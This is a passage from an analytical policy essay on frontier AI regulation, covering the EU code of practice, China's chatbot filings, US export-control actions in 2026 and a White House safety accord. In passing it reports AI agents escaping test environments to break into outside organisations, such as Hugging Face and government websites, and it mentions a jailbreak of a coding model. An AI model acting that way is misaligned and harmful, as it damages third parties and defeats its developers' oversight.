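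The safety chapter largely follows the Seoul design, in which each company judges its own models against its own thresholds. The main addition is that the company must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

| Subject | Earlier position | Later position | Effect on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: companies must assess the risk | Third draft: companies consider it in some circumstances | None; fewer compulsory assessments |
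| Copyright in other people's datasets | Second draft: companies carry out "due diligence" | Third draft: companies make "reasonable efforts" to get information | None; a weaker duty |
| Outside evaluation | The Act: no clear duty | Final code: required, with exemptions | Adds an audit, but not approval |
| Energy use | The Act: companies keep the information up to date | Final code: an exemption when data are missing | None; less disclosure |

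The clearest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into those that every company had to assess and those that it could merely consider. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group. The third draft moved it, and companies then had to examine the risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced abilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

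The change also had a respectable legal argument behind it. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and large-scale discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because a small, old program for sorting job applications can cause it too. The drafters may have accepted the request because they thought it was right. That would be the case Lukes could not classify, in which a company changes the outcome by giving officials a reason they accept. The final code requires companies always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Companies do the assessing in both cases, so even if Article 19 had won everything it asked for, the result would have been a longer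 list of evaluations run by developers.

The third draft replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier drafts reversed the burden of proof. A source at an AI governance nonprofit told the investigators that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If the source is right, the companies spent most of their effort on the clauses that threatened to raise their costs and restrict their supply of data. That makes sense if they thought it was already settled who decides whether to release a model.

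On outside evaluation, by contrast, the drafters restored part of what the negotiators had dropped in 2023. The safety chapter requires independent evaluators as well as the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company must take the evaluators' findings into account but still decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the code added an audit without requiring the evaluators' approval. This was still a gain, and the largest change to the menu of policy options that drafting alone produced.

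The code requires less disclosure to the public than to the regulator. Companies need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The rules on reporting to officials also have gaps. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who argued that the code excuses companies from giving energy data that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess single provisions (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting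 AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, a weak clause can remain in a code that is adequate overall.

### Access to the drafters

The April 2025 investigation relied on interviews with people involved in the drafting, many of them anonymous, and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Its strongest findings concern access. More than 1,000 people and organisations had expressed interest, and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Only model providers could attend a separate series of workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The reported list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. Other participants said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

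In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops for one group only. A better defence is that the experts needed to know what companies could do, and only the companies could tell them. The Act also treats the two groups differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil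 society, academics and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that near the end of the process, a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and were the only participants to see the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at a policy nonprofit. They thought some officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. A civil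 society representative similarly told the April investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke".

The setter model is wrong about the code, or at least needs a correction. The Act gave the Commission a strong default, because it could write the rules itself if the code failed. As the Act then stood, the Commission could also give a code general validity throughout the EU without any company's consent. But a default limits companies only if they expect officials to use it. In early 2025 the Commission was promising to cut regulation, the US government was pressing it to drop the code, and the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". A company could reasonably guess that the Commission would rather soften a clause than impose rules on unwilling American firms.

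#### The complaint about the consultants

The Commission had also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman about the two consultancies. They argued that both firms had a commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, as Kroet explained in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns a great deal from selling AI services. The April investigation had also pointed out that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were all paying members of CEPS.

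These ties are a reason for concern, but insiders said the three organisations mostly handled meetings and communications. They also summarised written comments, where bias could matter. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may still be a political problem. The complaint has no publicly known outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries the Ombudsman had open in 2026, none of which concerns the consultants.

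### The case for the code

The companies did not think they had won. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe, the trade association that had opposed the liability directive, called the code a "disproportionate burden" in *AI Act* (2025). It objected in particular to the rules on external evaluation and said the copyright section had got worse since the third draft. It also claimed companies that signed would be worse off than those that did not.

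Twenty-one companies accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Most companies evidently preferred the code to proving their compliance some other way, as the Commission intended, but their signatures also show that they found its terms acceptable.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends both the text and the process. The British foreign policy institute says that the code makes a complicated law clearer and that its drafters gave other governments a model for involving many groups in a technical decision. It takes the signatures as evidence that companies complain about European rules and then mostly comply. The Commission also describes the code as the work of independent experts, drafted in a process open to many stakeholders. Chatham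 House still wanted a public report on which meetings should be closed and how officials should handle corporate lobbying, so it did not dismiss the complaints about access.

Critics and defenders of the code can both be right. Compared with the Seoul commitments, it is more detailed, has a regulator behind it and includes outside evaluators, but it is weaker in several places than its own second draft. Neither comparison is relevant to whether Europe should have had licensing or independent approval, because the drafters had no authority to create them.

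### When a regulator can act

Companies have had to obey Articles 53 and 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

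The first test came from accidents during developer-run evaluations. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and broken into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Under a purely voluntary code, the matter could have ended after the companies provided their initial documents.

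Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

#### The research exemption

It is disputed whether the Act covers these accidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the whole Act. Both accidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over them.

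The opposite argument starts from Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as beginning when a company puts a model on the market, but then also covering how the company built and tested it. On this reading, the Commission could act if the model involved was already on sale in Europe or later went on sale there, but not if the company kept it in the laboratory. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the accidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

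Companies may also use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. This gives the Commission a stronger case when a company's staff rely on the model for their daily work than when the company tests it in a sealed environment, which may not count as putting anything into service.

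A research exemption makes sense for universities, which build prototypes that nobody will ever sell. But it resembles what Microsoft asked for in September 2023, when few people imagined that a test could lead to another company being hacked. If the lawyers are right, a choice made in the statute in 2023 will matter more to these cases than any clause that the companies and their critics fought over in 2025.

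#### Recall is not approval

Under the commitments made at Seoul, a company that misjudged its own tests risked embarrassment. The EU's rules have legal backing, so a company has to file its reasoning with a regulator. The company still makes the first decision, but the regulator can repeat the tests, disagree and order the model off the market.

That power is closer to a product recall than to independent approval. A company can release a model without the Commission's consent, and the Commission then has to find a problem and justify acting on it while people are already using the model. A recall also comes too late for some dangers. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and taking a model off the market would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test. A licence that covered training and testing could have set conditions on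 that test, but only if the agency had foreseen the problem.

Enforcement also makes the code's wording more important. In a voluntary promise, the difference between "due diligence" and "reasonable efforts" affects a company's reputation at most. Once the Commission can impose fines, that difference may determine whether a company has committed a violation. The companies that bargained over such phrases in 2025 were therefore negotiating their future legal exposure, though none of the available wordings would have let anyone outside a company veto a release beforehand.

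The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A review could restore discrimination to the compulsory list or narrow the exemptions from outside evaluation. But the EU would have to amend the Act to require a licence.

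## Approval before release outside the codes: China's rules and the US orders of June 2026

China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The United States has no such formal requirement, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next release. Both cases give some evidence on whether outside approval is workable and what its drawbacks are.

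### China's assessment and filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and online content, issued the Measures with six other agencies. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials then examine the service, and the company has to wait for them to register it before launch, whereas a filing is usually just a notice. Baidu had been testing its chatbot Ernie with invited users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had clearance.

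China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a February 2024 technical document, which lists 31 risks. The company, or a firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 test questions. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to 90 percent. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

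The criteria restrict political content. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The other groups are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised uses. The 31 risks do not include a model's escape from its developer's control or help with a biological weapon, although the document advises companies to watch for such dangers.

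A government that wanted to prevent catastrophes could therefore copy little of the test itself. It could copy the procedure, in which companies know the pass marks in advance, officials check the results and the public can see which services have passed. The risk is that an office that can hold back a chatbot until its answers are acceptable can easily extend the list of unacceptable answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since agencies that approve medicines and aircraft have not generally become censors, but the risk is greater with chatbots because they answer political questions. A democratic version would need a law that confined the agency to named dangers, and courts willing to strike down any other condition.

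By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and the total passed 600 during 2025. Developers who build an application on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The basic system was still in place at the start of 2026. The testing requirements had become a national standard in November 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. Neither change requires companies to get permission to train a model. The Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can build a dangerous model and use it internally without filing.

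### An American order that disclaims licensing

The American order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

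This arrangement gives the government access to a model but no right to block its release. If the NSA objects to what it finds on day 30, the order itself does not stop the company from releasing the model on day 31. The review is therefore closer to an audit than to independent approval. Models qualify for it based on their hacking ability, so one that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never be reviewed.

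Companies argued over the length of the review. A May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's 30 days gave those companies most of the cut they wanted. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models, so the companies do not seem to have needed to argue against licensing.

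That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3 of the order, and section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute. But in July 2024 Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had searched for statutes that might serve some of the purposes of a licensing law. Export controls were among the most promising, and the Commerce Department used them ten days after Trump signed the order.

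### Anthropic's two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut both models down for everyone.

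The letter did not specify the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. This one amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that other models on the market could find them too, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. It argued that under that standard no frontier developer could release anything. The government has not published the directive or its evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the episode to a report from Amazon.

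The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau does not count potential access alone as a release. The department could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. No court ruled on the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

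On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune reported. Other agencies had cleared Fable 5, but it still needed the agreement of the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon was hardly neutral, since it had been fighting Anthropic over a military contract since February and had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

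Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models "and future models". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. This arrangement is very like a licence, because the company may release the models only while it meets the agency's conditions.

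Anthropic also trained new filters, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested. CyberScoop reports that the filters block the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9 percent of the time, but that the company expects them to block harmless coding and debugging requests more often too. Some of those requests will come from people who use Fable to defend their own systems.

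### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and ordinary users.

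CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light", and the full release followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That may be correct as a statement of law. OpenAI could have ignored the request, which cited no statute. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce took a competitor's best models away from hundreds of millions of people. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the use of export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model. It is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI complied because of this threat, although it also had its own reasons to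 stay on good terms with the government.

### A rulebook that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the administration showed the final text to selected companies. Axios later learned that they were not allowed to scan or photograph it. The administration had not published the text by mid-October.

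The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to people who described it to Axios, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is responsible for it. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model. The framework excludes open models, which are the hardest to recall, whereas in 2023 the fear was that licensing would come close to banning them.

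Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, published *The Many Open Questions* in October in Lawfare, a national security law publication. Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" and asks which models it covers, who may read the framework, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

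The administration has also reduced what the public learns from the tests. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect.

| | Legal basis | Criteria | If officials object |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Government regulations | Published, and partly political | The service does not launch |
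| Anthropic, June 2026 | Export controls | None published | The company withdraws the model or breaks the law |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | None cited | None published | The company can release anyway and risk export controls |
| Framework, August 2026 | Executive order, voluntary | Classified or unpublished | The company can release anyway and risk export controls |

### Is approval impracticable?

In 2026 the US government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited launch and settled with Anthropic in 18 days, without a new agency or law. China has processed hundreds of services. This record partly answers opponents of licensing, who have long doubted that any agency could judge frontier models in time. Neither country's AI industry has collapsed, and China's developers publish the strongest open models in the world.

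The speed is less impressive given that American officials were dealing with two companies, mainly over one kind of risk, and relied on OpenAI's engineers to explain the model. In May, Lawfare had asked whether CAISI had the staff for a 90-day review, citing a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Two is manageable, but the number would grow if the same rules covered smaller developers.

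China's system is bigger, but its test is easier to grade. An official can read a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square and quickly know whether it is acceptable. It is harder to tell whether a model would help a novice in a real laboratory, and Anthropic could not settle that kind of question when it applied its own thresholds.

Governments can run an approval process, but it is much less certain that they can run an accurate one. No published evidence shows that the June interventions prevented an attack, or that the tests would have caught a truly dangerous model. Approval before release, like a recall, would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. But developers who judge their own models face the same scientific uncertainty, so weak tests are a poor reason to prefer their judgement to an outsider's.

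### Does leaving approval out of the codes keep it away?

No international code gave a government the power to hold back an American model, and the US government expressly declined to create that power in its order of 2 June. Ten days later, it held back a model anyway. Leaving approval out of a public text does not stop a government from requiring it, at least where officials have broad security powers and a reason to be frightened.

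This does not show that the omission caused what happened. If the United States had passed a licensing law in 2023, the Commerce Department would still have had export controls, and might still have used them in a hurry. But a law could have provided an alternative with published standards, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had. US export-control law exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on how courts review agencies, so a company challenging one needs a narrower ground, such as the Constitution.

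Informal control still has advantages. Congress has debated frontier AI since 2023 without passing a licensing law, and a government that learns of a possible danger cannot wait for one. Officials can adjust an informal process after each model, while a statute might fix a threshold that is out of date within a year. Some of the secrecy is also sensible, because attackers would learn what models can do from a published hacking test, and developers would know what to train for. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

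Cooperation may also be enough for now. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers later did the same. It supports a proposal for developers to share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before public release, which would need no new legal authority. An informal process can also become the basis for a law. The Federation of American Scientists asked whether the order was meant to lead to one or was a fragile arrangement that the administration meant to keep indefinitely.

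A voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as another article in Just Security put it, and that is the developer who matters most. Export controls can bind that developer, but they arrive late. The government issued its directive against Anthropic after the model had launched and customers had built their work around it, and without an agreed threshold for acting. Transformer called this the worst version of licensing. It added that, given the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, outsiders could not tell whether the government feared the model or wanted to crush a firm it disliked.

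That doubt is the main drawback of letting officials decide without published criteria, and it would remain even if every official had acted in good faith. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it points out that under secret rules a president could also delay one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election, and nobody outside would know. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

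Secrecy also favours the companies already involved. Firms that have not seen the framework may decline to take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which suspects that licensing protects incumbents, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A public licensing law can also protect large companies, but it does let small companies see the terms.

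The largest developers helped edit the framework, and some got a shorter review, but the government also overrode Anthropic and delayed OpenAI against their stated wishes. Industry therefore did not simply keep approval off the agenda. Anthropic responded by asking for a formal version of the power that officials had just used against it, a statutory process to block unsafe releases that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company may have meant this sincerely, or it may simply have preferred predictable regulation to what it had faced on 12 June.

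The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It would apply those limits "regardless of the authority used". This may be the most important part of the proposal, because if Congress created a licence but left export controls untouched, officials who wanted to act quickly would probably block a model through export controls, which would require no hearing.

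## The White House accord of September 2026 and the return of slowdown proposals

By September 2026 some leading developers were proposing strong policy options, which one would not expect if industry keeps such options off the agenda. Anthropic wanted a government agency that could block its own releases, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) all said that AI development should slow down. But the agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September included neither a slowdown nor an agency that could block a release.

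### From the summer's break-ins to a call for a slowdown

The debate began with accidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and developers then kept finding similar cases. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites.

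In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar promise.

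A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead when it starts, so the endorsements alone are weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's later actions are stronger evidence because the company gave something up. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing, to keep releases on schedule. Embarrassment may therefore have been part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to carry on, and by mid-November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

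A common slowdown is harder to arrange than a pause by one company. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any developer could in theory slow down at any time, but the companies' proposals depended on rivals joining in and to some extent on government regulation. Competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles.

Antitrust law was another obstacle. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally coordinating the slowdown. The claim is not frivolous, because customers would have reason to object if four carmakers agreed to stop improving their cars, and a court cannot assume that AI companies had better motives. A statute would largely remove this problem, because competitors who obey the same law have not made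 an agreement with each other. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for regulation.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". On 19 September Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month, promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

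Industry capture doesn't easily explain this, since several of the most important companies wanted more regulation than the government did. Trump's case for growth and for beating China was close to what AI companies had been telling Washington a year earlier, and officials may have kept that framing after some of its promoters changed their minds. But Trump and many members of Congress had their own reasons to like it, and some of the companies still supported it.

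### Who could stop a release?

The companies that called for regulation wanted very different rules. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five developers. Microsoft still relies on its 2023 licensing blueprint. The other four have more recent proposals, which differ most in who could stop a company from releasing a model.

| Company | Proposal | Who could stop a release | Tool |
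|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency tests frontier models | The agency, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Close to independent approval |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and the government supervises | The developer, unless the body can reject a certificate | Developer-run evaluation |
| OpenAI | The government builds up CAISI as its main testing body | Not stated | An audit, unless CAISI can refuse |
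| Meta | Developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training | The developer | Disclosure to the government |

Anthropic's proposal is the strongest, but a power to block is a little weaker than a requirement to get approval. Suppose a new model does well on written biology tests, but a laboratory trial is inconclusive. If the model needs approval, the company can't release it until the agency is satisfied. If the agency can only block models that pose a "significant risk", the company can release this one, because the agency can't show that the risk is significant. Anthropic had found this kind of ambiguity in its own tests, so the difference could matter often.

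Anthropic also had the most detailed plan for keeping assessors independent, which included assigning them to companies at random. It suggested slowing AI self-improvement through a treaty with China modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. It opposed a federal law that would override state laws, unless that law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

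Google called its proposed body the Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO. Developers would certify any "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. Hassabis had suggested a similar body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release.

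Industry funding would not necessarily make such a body weak. Brokers pay for FINRA, but it can fine them or bar them from the business, and a government commission oversees it. A FARO that could reject a certificate would have much of the power of a licensing agency. Google, however, presents its plan as certification, not as a discretionary government power to block releases. This approach would protect developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June, and a company that lied in its certification could face consequences. But a company that honestly misjudged its own model could still release it.

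OpenAI left open whether CAISI could halt a release, but it supported other binding rules. It wanted every state law on frontier AI to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting. It described state laws as a bridge to a national standard. Under these proposals, a company could release a model after bad test results without breaking the law, though hiding those results could be illegal.

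Meta rejected review before release, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. The one advantage of its alternative is that officials would see a model during training, when there is still time to change it. They could then warn the company, but Meta did not propose letting them overrule it. Meta's statement also doesn't mention external audits.

In the autumn of 2026, the industry had no single position on approval that companies could have imposed on the government. Anthropic had put the option on the agenda, Meta opposed it, and Google and OpenAI wanted something in between. Any text that all four would sign would have to omit approval or keep it vague.

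### The four layers of the accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Trump also published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

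Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agrees to set up "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What the company undertakes to do | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Developer-run evaluation |
| 2 | Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed | Developer-run evaluation |
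| 3 | Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Independent audit, which is not one of the eight tools |
| 4 | Have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports | Developer-run evaluation, supervised by the company's directors |

In the first layer, "alignment" means how far a model does what its developer intends. The fourth layer's "independent" committee consists of company directors, who may be independent of the managers but still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

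The accord improves on earlier texts in two ways. Its first layer covers training as well as deployment, and companies are to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally. This covers the summer's accidents without the argument over research exemptions that the EU's AI Act has caused. The accord also has an outside assessor examine the company's whole system of controls, whereas the testers in the 2023 commitments only looked for weaknesses in a model.

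The four layers do not include a capability threshold, public disclosure, liability, licensing, independent approval, a compute limit or a pause. Disclosure is the most surprising omission because it was the most common tool in the White House and G7 codes of 2023. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the four layers don't require the company to show them to the public or the government. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 promised to set thresholds and to halt in extreme cases. The accord doesn't cancel those promises, but it doesn't repeat them, even though OpenAI had paused its most advanced training only four days earlier.

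The setter model offers an explanation. When six companies must sign, the least willing one limits the text, and on review before release that company was probably Meta. Meta apparently accepted more than its own statement contained, though, since the accord calls for outside auditors. Anthropic signed a text without the blocking power it had asked for. After the meeting, Amodei said that the means of addressing AI's risks "are still under discussion" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

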